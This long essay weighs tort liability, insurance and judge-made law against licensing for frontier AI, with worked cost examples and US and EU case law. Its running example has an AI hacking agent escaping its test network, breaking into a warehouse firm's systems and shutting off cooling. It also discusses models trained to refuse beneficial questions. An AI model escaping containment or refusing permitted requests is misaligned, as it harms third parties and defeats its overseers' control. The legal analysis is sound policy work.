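# Liability, insurance and courts as alternatives to licensing frontier AI

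## Controlling a risk before harm and after it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A handful of large developers build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. These systems might cause harm ranging from an emptied bank account to a disaster that kills thousands of people, and some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system could end human life. Governments that want developers to be careful can act ex ante (before harm occurs), by setting rules and checking that companies follow them, or ex post (after it occurs), by making whoever caused the harm pay for it. Some lawyers and economists want governments to rely mainly on the ex post approach for frontier AI, backed by insurance. Critics reply that the threat of a lawsuit is a poor deterrent against a disaster that might leave nobody to sue or to collect damages.

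Licensing, the strictest ex ante method, forbids anyone to begin or continue an activity without official approval. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has examined the trial results and approved it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a licensing regime for frontier AI in which companies would need permission before developing or deploying systems that are especially likely to threaten national security.

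Tort law acts after harm has occurred. It is the part of civil law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury. For example, a cyclist knocked down by a careless driver can sue the driver for hospital bills and lost wages. Money that covers such losses is called compensatory damages. Courts sometimes add punitive damages, which go beyond the loss to punish or deter. In the United States and Britain, most tort law is common law, which judges develop by deciding cases and following earlier decisions, though a legislature can change it. Tort law applies to everyone by default, so it already covers AI developers. If a company's researchers prompted a model to write a computer worm, and the worm escaped the test environment and damaged machines around the world, the machines' owners could plausibly sue today, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

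The liability rule determines what the owners would have to prove. Under negligence, the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a survey of the economics by Harvard law professor Steven Shavell, describes negligence as the dominant rule and strict liability as mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

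Liability insurance can be added to either rule. The driver pays a yearly premium, and when the cyclist sues, the insurer pays. This protects the driver from ruin and makes the cyclist more likely to get any money, but it also creates moral hazard: the driver has less reason to take care because someone else bears the loss. Insurers try to reduce this problem by making drivers pay part of each claim and by charging bad drivers more.

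### How the prospect of damages buys precautions

Suppose a company stores explosives near a town. An explosion would do $10 million of harm, and strict liability applies. The company can buy up to three safety measures for $100,000 a year each, with each doing less good than the one before. Its expected damages are $10 million multiplied by the chance that it will have to pay.

| Yearly spending on safety | Chance of an explosion | Expected damages | Total expected cost |
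|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $100,000 | 6% | $600,000 | $700,000 |
| $200,000 | 4% | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| $300,000 | 3.5% | $350,000 | $650,000 |

A company that wants to minimise its costs buys two measures and stops. The third would cost $100,000 and prevent only $50,000 of expected harm, so the town and the company together are also better off without it. The company's choice is the best one for society because the company has to pay damages for the town's losses. In Shavell's notation, the company picks the spending *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that spending and *h* is the harm. A planner acting in everyone's interests would minimise the same sum.

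Under strict liability, no official needs to know what is in the table. A court only has to establish that an explosion happened and what it destroyed. Negligence can produce the same result, because a company that spends the required $200,000 owes no damages and one that spends less is liable for all the harm. But the court must then work out for itself that $200,000 was the right amount and check what the company spent.

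Insurance can preserve the incentive to take care if the insurer can see which safety measures a company has. The insurer will charge about $400,000 a year to a company with two measures and $600,000 to a company with one, so the premiums match the figures in the table. If the insurer cannot see the measures, full cover would remove the company's reason to buy them, and the usual result is partial cover and somewhat too little care.

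Liability appeals to people who doubt that a government agency could estimate the risks of frontier AI and the value of precautions well enough to regulate it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) is the fullest statement of this view. Weil, a legal scholar, starts from the premise that frontier AI creates a negative externality, because developers take most of the profit from a more capable system while strangers carry much of the risk. An agency that tried to correct this by rule would have to estimate the danger of each kind of model and the cost and benefit of each precaution, and keep revising those estimates while knowing less than the companies it supervised. Weil expects even a capable agency to make some rules too strict and others too lax. A tax on risky development would have the same problem, because the state would have to estimate the expected harm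 in advance. Shavell (2011) observes in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that liability doesn't require this estimate, only that injurers pay for harm that occurs.

Weil's other reason for favoring liability may be the better one. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A regulator can order companies to adopt existing precautions, but the most important precaution may not have been invented yet. A company that expects to pay for every harm it causes has a reason to look for it. Weil thinks that only strict liability gives companies this reason, since under negligence they need only follow established practice.

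The explosives company behaves so well because the example assumes that it knows the odds, that it can pay $10 million, that the town is certain to sue, and that the lawsuit costs nothing.

### Shavell's four tests

Economists worked out what happens when those assumptions fail long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: whether private parties or officials know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might never be sued, and what each system costs to run.

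Both sides of the AI debate accept that developers know more about their systems than regulators do. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who favour regulation as the main instrument, expect large gaps in information and technical competence between regulators and the companies. But the developer's advantage is greatest for everyday failures, which it can observe and count. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the developer is guessing too. If its managers put the chance at a tenth of the true figure, expected damages give them only a tenth of the incentive they should have to prevent it, and no court will correct the error until the harm has occurred. Weil replies that every policy, including licensing, rests on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate later than a regulator does, with a failed system to study. He is right about the jury, but the developer must decide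 before the failure, with the same thin evidence as the regulator.

Liability works less well when companies can escape being sued. If victims of the explosives company sued only two times in five, its expected damages would fall by three-fifths, and it would buy one safety measure where two were worth having. The odds could easily be that bad with frontier AI. Someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, or which company's system it was. Several companies may have been involved, with one training the system, another adjusting it and a third running the service. When a criminal misuses a model, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen the harm and is not liable. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that a case can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then, which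 leaves other companies with little guidance about what the law requires.

The standard remedy for part of this problem is to raise damages. Shavell shows that if an injurer pays only a fraction *q* of the time, multiplying damages by 1/*q* restores the incentive, so the explosives company would owe $25 million whenever a suit succeeded. This works only if some suits succeed, and *The limits of liability* (Weil 2024) lists harms for which probably none would. Misinformation and election interference seldom cause an injury that a court can price. A developer that publishes details of its model may help lagging rivals catch up, and the leading company may then take less care in order to stay ahead, but no court would trace the resulting accident to the original publication. Foreign developers may hold no assets where the victims live, and governments often have immunity. Weil still expects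 AI harms to be easier to trace than those of climate change, where no one can tie a flood to one company's emissions. This seems right for a worm or a botched medical trial, but much less so for the bank login.

Administrative costs count both against liability and for it. Shavell reports estimates that for every dollar a victim receives through a lawsuit, the parties and the state spend a dollar or more on lawyers, the litigants' own time and the rest of the process. Ordinary accident insurance compensates victims far more cheaply, so the expense of liability can be justified only if it prevents harm. However, liability incurs these costs only when harm occurs, while a regulator has to inspect the careful and the careless alike. That saving is large for motoring, with its millions of drivers, but smaller for frontier AI, where a regulator would have only a few companies to watch. Weil is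 more concerned that clumsy rules delay or prevent useful products, and claims that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability for any given reduction in risk. He supports this claim by reasoning about incentives and offers no measurements.

Shavell assigns the typical tort to liability and says that serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. Frontier AI falls into both categories. A chatbot that botches somebody's accounts looks like a typical tort, while a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon looks like a hazard to health on the largest scale. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that combining the two instruments is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers can escape suit or run out of money. Weil and van der Merwe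 and colleagues would both accept some mixture, but they disagree about which instrument should be primary. Weil would rely mainly on liability and use other policies to fill the gaps. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation if they had to pick one, and would give tort law a supporting role both before and after regulation arrives.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Liability fares worst on the test of ability to pay. An injurer who cannot pay the full damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the part they cannot pay does not deter them. Shavell (1986) worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that would bring a $100,000 judgment like one that would bring a $30,000 judgment, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Such people take too little care and engage in risky activities they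 should avoid. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it could never lose more than $100 million. In Shavell's model of strict liability, injurers with assets below a certain level take no care, and above that level care rises with assets.

The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer on a larger scale. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and that a $3 billion precaution would cut the chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the precaution would be worth its cost to society. But if the developer has only $200 billion to lose, its expected damages would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. It would be spending $3 billion to save $1 billion, so it declines. Its managers can make this choice without being reckless or misinformed, because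 declining serves their shareholders' interests.

Under strict liability, the $3 billion precaution pays for itself only if the company has at least $600 billion to lose, because it lowers the chance of that loss by half a percentage point. Negligence does a little better here, as Shavell showed in general, because a company that takes due care escapes liability entirely rather than just making it less likely. If a court would count the precaution as part of reasonable care, a company that skips it risks 1% of everything it has, so the precaution becomes worth buying at $300 billion. The developer with $200 billion declines it under both rules.

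Once the harm exceeds what the company owns, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. A safeguard that reduces a $10 trillion disaster to a $1 trillion one saves society $9 trillion but saves the company nothing, because either loss would bankrupt it. Liability therefore does not reward measures that limit the size of the worst disasters, such as a way to contain a system after it has begun to do damage, unless they bring the loss below what the company owns.

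Such a company is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that victims would otherwise bear. It can therefore be rational to buy less cover, or none. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it.

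Liability could not work after human extinction, because no company could pay for the harm, no insurer could cover it, and there would be no court to give judgment and no one to bring the claim. A smaller catastrophe could have the same legal effect if it brought down the courts. Weil calls a risk uninsurable when the harm would be so large that no one could enforce the award, either because the award would bankrupt the company or because the legal system would no longer function. Harm small enough for the victims to collect their damages is practically compensable. A developer's staff would also die in an extinction, which presumably gives them a reason to be careful, but they have that reason with or without liability, and it reflects only the danger to their own lives, not to the other eight billion people.

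Weil accepts that ordinary compensatory damages cannot address these risks. He proposes punitive damages for near misses, events that did limited harm but could easily have become catastrophes. Van der Merwe and colleagues draw the more conventional conclusion that the law should add requirements that apply before any harm occurs. They also note that judges sometimes cap a company's liability for very large harms because they think an enormous bill is unfair, so the company may owe less than it could actually pay. A requirement imposed before harm has no such cap, so a regulator can order a $3 billion precaution from a company with $200 billion as easily as from one with $600 billion, provided the regulator knows the precaution is worthwhile.

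Still, the largest AI developers should not be called judgment-proof without specifying for which harms. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) looks for reasons why frontier developers might take too little care. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He treats judgment-proofness, or having too few assets to pay for the harm one causes, as the standard example of such a reason, but his summary of the industry identifies other problems: safety research that is costly upfront and benefits rivals, a race for market share, the damage one company's accident would do to the reputation of all, and overconfidence in a young industry.

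For harms that a developer can pay in full, the arithmetic supports that emphasis. If a company worth $200 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, halving that chance saves society $250 million in expected harm and saves the company the same amount in expected damages, so the company has the full incentive to reduce the risk. This holds for harms up to roughly $200 billion, or somewhat less, since much of a developer's worth may lie in a share price that would collapse in the disaster. The limit rises as the company grows, but slowly compared with the harms at issue. If the company doubled to $400 billion, it would buy the $3 billion precaution against the trillion-dollar harm under a well-informed negligence rule, but would still decline under strict liability.

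## Which liability rule should apply to AI developers

Suppose a developer tests the hacking ability of its new AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. The developer believes the test network is isolated, but the agent gets out and breaks into the computers of a company that owns refrigerated warehouses. It copies some files and switches off the cooling in one building, where $2 million of food spoils. The company then spends another $3 million investigating the intrusion and securing its network. The example is partly based on an incident in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database.

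In the United States, the warehouse company could try three kinds of claim against the developer.

| Claim | What the company must prove | Spoiled food ($2 million) | Investigation and security ($3 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer was careless, and its carelessness caused the loss | Recoverable | Probably not recoverable |
| Products liability | The agent is a product, the developer sold or distributed it, and a defect caused the loss | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |
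| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Such tests are uncommon and very dangerous even when done carefully, and this one caused the loss | Recoverable if the court agrees about the danger | Probably not recoverable |

### One break-in under three rules

Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, according to Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, so the claim for the food can go ahead. To win, the company would have to identify a failure, such as an internet connection that an engineer forgot to close or an alarm that nobody was watching, and show that it caused the loss. If the agent got out within two seconds, someone watching the alarm would not have stopped it,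 so the failure to watch it did not cause the loss.

Most of the evidence would be in the developer's files. The company suing could demand those files, but it would need an expert to explain them to a jury, and Ramakrishnan points out that independent experts are scarce. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the outside organisations that test AI models, and those organisations depend on the developers for access.

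The $3 million is harder to recover because it is a pure economic loss, a loss of money that does not result from injury or property damage. American courts seldom award damages for such losses in negligence cases unless the two sides had a contract or some other special relationship. Ramakrishnan discusses a very similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters a firm's database without damaging anything and the firm spends heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. A human hacker who did this might violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but tort law currently gives the firm no claim against the model's developer.

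Products liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries that defective goods cause, sometimes without proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The warehouse company would lose before a court reached that question, because products liability covers only things that somebody has sold or distributed, and the agent was still being tested. The same gap applies to some of the other ways a very dangerous model might do its worst damage, such as after a thief steals it from the developer's servers or a foreign government intercepts a copy on its way to official safety testing.

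If the developer had already sold the agent, the company could sue under this rule but would still struggle to win. Under California's standard instruction, jurors compare a product's design with safer alternatives. That comparison is hard to make for a model because an automated training process, rather than a designer, sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. The failure may instead be that the developer tested the finished model too little. Some courts also judge a product by what its buyers expect, which does little to help an injured person who didn't buy it. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued a manufacturer of the kind of fertilizer used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected the claim because the victims could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect.

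The third claim rests on section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the common law that judges often follow. The section imposes strict liability for an activity that creates a highly significant and foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that is not in common usage. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. The warehouse company would not need to prove that an engineer was careless, but it would have to persuade a judge that testing hacking agents meets these conditions.

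Courts have generally refused to apply this rule to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, because they attribute the danger to the use rather than the sale. That reasoning would not protect a developer that was running the agent itself. A bigger obstacle is the requirement that the activity not be in common usage. Few companies can build such agents now, but Ramakrishnan expects many more to do so, including outside the United States, and the claim will become harder as they succeed. Developers could then, oddly, escape strict liability because the danger had spread. Section 20 also covers only physical harm, so winning this claim would probably not get the company its $3 million either.

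### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to dynamite and pet tigers. The owner of a tiger that bites a neighbour has to pay even if the cage was sound.

Weil objects to negligence mainly because a developer can follow every established precaution and still create a large risk. If OpenAI runs all the usual tests before releasing a model, and a criminal then bypasses the model's restrictions to run a huge scam, Weil expects OpenAI to escape liability, probably even if its engineers knew the restrictions were unlikely to hold. The developer in the warehouse case could likewise defend itself by showing that its test network was as secure as anyone else's. Weil thinks the responsible decision in such cases may be to delay the test or release until better safeguards exist.

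Weil argues that much of the risk falls on third parties, and the warehouse company is one of them. A customer worried about a model's safety record can buy from a rival or ask for a lower price, but the warehouse company could do neither. Unless it can collect damages, the developer will pay for none of its losses.

Weil adds that negligence does little to limit how much of a risky activity people undertake. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was necessary or the car needed to be so large. Suppose that each test of an AI agent, done with reasonable care, has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a break-in that does $50 million in harm. The expected harm is $500 per test. If a test is worth only $300 to the developer, strict liability gives the developer a reason not to run it. Under negligence, the developer can run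 thousands of these tests and owe nothing for a break-in, as long as it takes reasonable care each time.

Ramakrishnan argues that courts can consider whether a defendant should have undertaken an activity at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. In a 1951 English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, it should not be played there. A jury could similarly decide that it was careless to release a model with a serious danger that nobody knew how to remove. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer defended itself against a claim about such a danger by arguing that it was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers have always said that they took reasonable precautions.

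This is a good answer when the question is whether to release one very dangerous model. It is less persuasive about the thousands of tests, because each one looks reasonable and a jury will see only the one that went wrong.

The two also disagree about causation. Weil argues that because models are opaque, a victim may be unable to show that more testing would have prevented the injury. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax the standard of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1962 federal case, a ship's captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have found him. A judge might treat a skipped safety test the same way, but a victim deciding whether to pay for a lawsuit cannot count on it.

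### Misuse and the benefits that developers do not collect

Ramakrishnan's own case for negligence begins with harm caused by users. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and steal the contents. A rule that made developers pay for all harm they helped cause would make the model's developer pay for the theft. Or a university might obtain a copy of a model and carelessly retrain it to diagnose rare diseases. The university should probably pay for a wrong diagnosis, but it is hard to see why the original developer should, unless it had reason to expect the carelessness.

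Many of a model's benefits also go to people who never pay the developer. Suppose answering questions about the safe dose of a common medicine is worth $10 million a year to the public, earns the developer $1 million and leads to $3 million of harm, even with sensible safeguards. The public is better off if the model answers. But under strict liability the developer loses $2 million by answering, so it will train the model to refuse. Under negligence, the model can keep answering as long as a court would consider the developer's safeguards reasonable.

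Shavell and Weil would deal with this problem through subsidies. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, because a general grant would not change the developer's reason for refusing to answer this question. The government would have to subsidise particular answers in particular circumstances, and it is unlikely to know enough to do that.

A legislature could avoid much of the difficulty by applying strict liability only to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan objects that the boundary would be hard to draw. Strict liability would presumably cover a model that can attack a power grid by itself, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software might help either an attacker or the engineers who repair the flaws. As such models spread, releasing another one could help defenders more than attackers, and strict liability would not count that benefit in the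 developer's favor.

These objections are much weaker in the warehouse case. The developer chose to run the agent, no criminal misused it, and no member of the public was relying on its answers. The public may still benefit indirectly from such tests, since they can reveal dangers that everyone needs to know about, and a developer facing strict liability might run fewer of them. But the developer could also respond by building a better test network, which is what Weil wants.

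### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's finding that negligence works better than strict liability when the harm exceeds the injurer's assets. He illustrates it with a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause a $200 billion disaster. The developer can choose one of three safety programmes. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

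| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Society should want the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer buys the basic one. The developer's total expected cost is $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one.

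Under negligence, the result depends on what the court requires. If the advanced programme counts as reasonable care, the developer buys it, because spending $50 million and owing nothing is cheaper than the basic programme at $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, compliance costs $200 million, and the developer does better by staying with the basic programme and risking bankruptcy.

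Ramakrishnan says that a negligence rule gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive programme. His figures support this only for the advanced one. Moving from the basic programme to the comprehensive one costs another $190 million, but escaping liability would save the developer at most $50 million. The developer would therefore choose the basic programme even if a court required the comprehensive one, which is best for society.

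The threat of bankruptcy can also make a developer more reckless after an accident. A company that expects a pending lawsuit to take all its assets has little more to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule may reduce this danger but cannot remove it.

He does not claim that negligence can replace regulation. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. He now says they are appearing, and that independent parties need legal power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. He also worries that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers and disclosing them.

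### Two changes to negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes that judges widen the duty of care to cover some losses for which negligence currently gives no remedy. A developer would have to take reasonable care to prevent its agents from doing things that would be serious torts or crimes if a person did them. If a sales agent defrauded a customer because its developer had not tested it properly, the customer could sue the developer for the lost money. The warehouse company could use the same duty to claim its $3 million, since a person who broke into its network might have committed a crime.

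A general duty not to cause economic loss would be too broad, because a programming teacher might be sued whenever a former pupil committed fraud. Ramakrishnan's duty is narrower because it concerns the conduct of an agent that the developer made. His nearest precedent is a 2023 New York decision that allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The bank allegedly knew or should have known that the employee was a risk. An AI developer has an even closer connection to the wrongdoer, but judges would still have to go further than they have so far. Ramakrishnan accepts that unauthorised access to computers is one of the difficult cases.

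His other proposal would ease the victim's burden of proof. Negligence law has a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident. If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, the passer-by may not need to find out who pushed it. Ramakrishnan would create a similar rule for an AI model that clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it could prove that it had been careful.

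This would greatly help the warehouse company, whose lawyers could show that the agent had attacked a stranger's network and leave the developer to explain why. The developer might reply that the agent was working properly because its instructions were to hack, but those instructions did not include hacking a warehouse company.

With both changes, negligence would come close to strict liability for most accidents. The two rules would still differ when the developer was careful and the agent escaped anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks the developer should have a chance to win that case, partly because the chance gives a company facing ruinous damages some reason to be careful. Weil thinks the developer should pay, because careful companies using today's methods may still be creating too much risk.

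### Sharing responsibility among developer, deployer and user

More companies are usually involved once a model leaves the developer. Suppose a security firm licenses the agent, removes some of its restrictions and sells a hacking service to the public. The firm is the deployer, the business that puts the model to use. One of its customers tells the agent to attack the warehouse company.

The customer is liable for a deliberate attack, but may be anonymous or have no money. The deployer is negligent if it removed the restrictions carelessly or did not check its customers. The developer is negligent if it should have expected such misuse and did too little to prevent it. Courts sometimes decide that a criminal's act relieves everyone else of responsibility, but they are less willing to do so when the defendant controlled something very dangerous. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that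 a laboratory with anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to commit murder. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that stores a dangerous model insecurely.

A jury that finds several defendants at fault usually assigns each a percentage of the blame. If it assigns 60% to the developer and 40% to a bankrupt deployer, some states let the warehouse company collect all of its damages from the developer, while in others the company loses the 40%.

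The developer can also make a model harder to trace. If customers reach the model through the developer's own servers, the logs may show who used it for the attack. If the developer publishes the weights, there may be no logs, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. The developer therefore benefits from choosing the riskier release under both negligence and strict liability. Under negligence, however, if the victim does identify the model, a jury can count that choice as careless. Ramakrishnan considers this a reason to prefer negligence, but it will matter only if victims can identify the model often enough.

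Some scholars would avoid these questions by applying vicarious liability, which would treat the agent like an employee whose employer has to pay for torts committed at work. This would cover fraud by an AI sales agent, but it works poorly once somebody has downloaded the model, because the model no longer acts for its developer. It is also hard to say when a model has been negligent. If nearly every doctor uses the same diagnostic model, comparing its error rate with that of the profession amounts to comparing the model with itself.

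### Paying twice to insure the same injury

Many tort scholars think victims will rarely be able to prove what went wrong inside an AI system. They therefore favour strict enterprise liability, which makes a business pay for the injuries its products cause as a cost of doing business. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that this rule could hurt the people it is meant to protect.

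Suppose a medical chatbot gives a patient bad advice and she runs up a $40,000 hospital bill, which her health insurance already covers. If the developer is strictly liable, it will buy liability insurance for the same injury and raise its prices to cover the premiums. Patients then pay for two kinds of insurance. Geistfeld concludes that even if negligence is hard to prove and strict liability makes the product safer, patients are worse off under strict liability unless the added safety is worth more than the extra cost of insurance.

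The warehouse company might also have its own insurance for the food. But it is not the developer's customer, so it does not pay a higher price in return for being able to sue. The developer and its customers, who benefit from the agent, pay instead. If the company's insurer can take over the claim and recover its money from the developer, the company's premiums might even fall.

Geistfeld's argument is weaker still for a catastrophe. If an AI system helped somebody start a pandemic that killed a million people, most of the loss would fall on people with no insurance that could cover it, so there would be little cover to duplicate. Preventing even a small chance of such a disaster could also be worth far more than the extra premiums. Strict liability might still not prevent it, because the developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm. Geistfeld's argument is strongest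 for ordinary injuries to customers who are already insured.

Geistfeld's views may also reach American judges through the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements. He is the Reporter, or lead drafter, for its project on civil liability for AI. Courts may follow the institute's work but don't have to.

### The European rules

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims for harm involving AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so fault-based claims still depend on each member state's law.

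The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so an injured third party does not have to argue about what the buyer wanted from it.

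The warehouse company could not claim under this directive, which allows claims only by human beings and excludes damage to property used solely for business. A worker injured when the cooling failed could claim, but the developer would escape liability if it proved that it had not yet put the agent on the market or into service.

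## How courts would develop AI safety rules case by case

In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her, and about two months later he killed her. Her parents sued the university. In 1976 the California Supreme Court decided that therapists who realise, or ought to realise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, although no statute required this. In 1980 the same court refused to apply the duty to a county that had released a young offender after he threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, because he had not said which child. In 1985 the legislature passed a statute that narrowed the duty.

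OpenAI faces lawsuits in a California federal court over one of the deadliest mass shootings in Canada's history. In November 2026 it argued that the court should not hold it to the duty to warn that therapists have under the Tarasoff decision (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). The judge may have to decide whether a company whose chatbot receives a threat is enough like a therapist to have the same duty.

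Courts develop common law case by case. Once a judge has decided a dispute, later judges either follow the decision or distinguish it by pointing to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result. Using liability as the main control on frontier AI depends on this process, because developers know very little about what "reasonable care" requires until courts have applied it to actual developers.

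### Why judges might find good rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for judge-made law in *Rules and Order* (1973), the first volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty*. He thought no legislature could know enough about people's circumstances to design all the rules they need to live together. But people already follow many rules they could not state. When two people have a dispute, a judge asks what each could reasonably have expected of the other and puts the rule into words. The judge needs to understand only that dispute and the existing rules, far less than someone writing a complete legal code would need to know.

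Case-by-case lawmaking works best where people have had time to form expectations. A judge in an old port could discover the merchants' customs, but nobody has a settled expectation of what a chatbot should do when a teenager mentions suicide. Hayek accepted that judge-made law can develop badly in ways that are hard to reverse, and that it may adapt too slowly when circumstances are completely new. He wanted legislatures to correct it in such cases, and frontier AI looks like one of them.

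In 1977, Paul Rubin, in *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?*, and George Priest, in *The Common Law Process and the Selection of Efficient Rules*, suggested that the common law could improve even if judges had no special wisdom. They wanted to explain why so many common-law rules seemed efficient, meaning that they kept the combined cost of accidents and precautions low. An inefficient rule wastes money, they argued, so the people who live under it have more to gain from fighting in court than from settling. Inefficient rules therefore come before judges more often than efficient ones, which gives judges more chances to overturn them.

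Suppose a court could apply either a good rule or a bad rule to some kind of accident. Each year there is a 30% chance that someone will challenge the rule in force if it is bad, and a 10% chance if it is good. The judges decide every challenge by tossing a coin, so the bad rule has a 15% chance of being replaced each year and the good rule a 5% chance. In the long run, the good rule will be in force three years out of four.

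The bad rule will still be in force one year in four. Robert Cooter and Lewis Kornhauser showed in 1980 that, in general, litigation does not bring the law to the best rule and keep it there without help from judges. If the judges in the example chose the bad rule three times out of four, the more frequent challenges to it would only offset their bias, and each rule would be in force half the time. William Landes and Richard Posner had pointed out a year earlier that judges who follow precedent may confirm a bad rule each time someone challenges it, so frequent litigation can entrench it.

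Rubin said that litigation favours efficient rules only when both sides care about future cases. A manufacturer expects more lawsuits over the same product, while an injured family usually expects never to sue again. The manufacturer can therefore settle the cases it would probably lose and take the others to trial, which gradually shifts the law in its favour.

The process also requires similar accidents to keep happening. In the example, a bad rule lasts almost seven years on average before a court replaces it, and people continue to be hurt in the meantime. That may be tolerable for botched medical advice. A rule about catastrophes could not improve in this way, because the first catastrophe might leave no opportunity for later cases to correct the rule.

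### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

The two best-known early lawsuits alleging injury from AI concern suicides. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, had formed a deep attachment to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months.

| | *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
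|---|---|---|
| Death | February 2024 | 11 April 2025 |
| Lawsuit filed | October 2024 | 26 August 2025 |
| Main ruling so far | May 2025: most claims could go ahead | February 2026: court grouped the case with similar ones |
| Position in late 2026 | Settled in January 2026 | Undecided |

Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of her claims. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbots wrote, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at that early stage. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. She also let the negligence claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the company knew of the dangers when it released the app.

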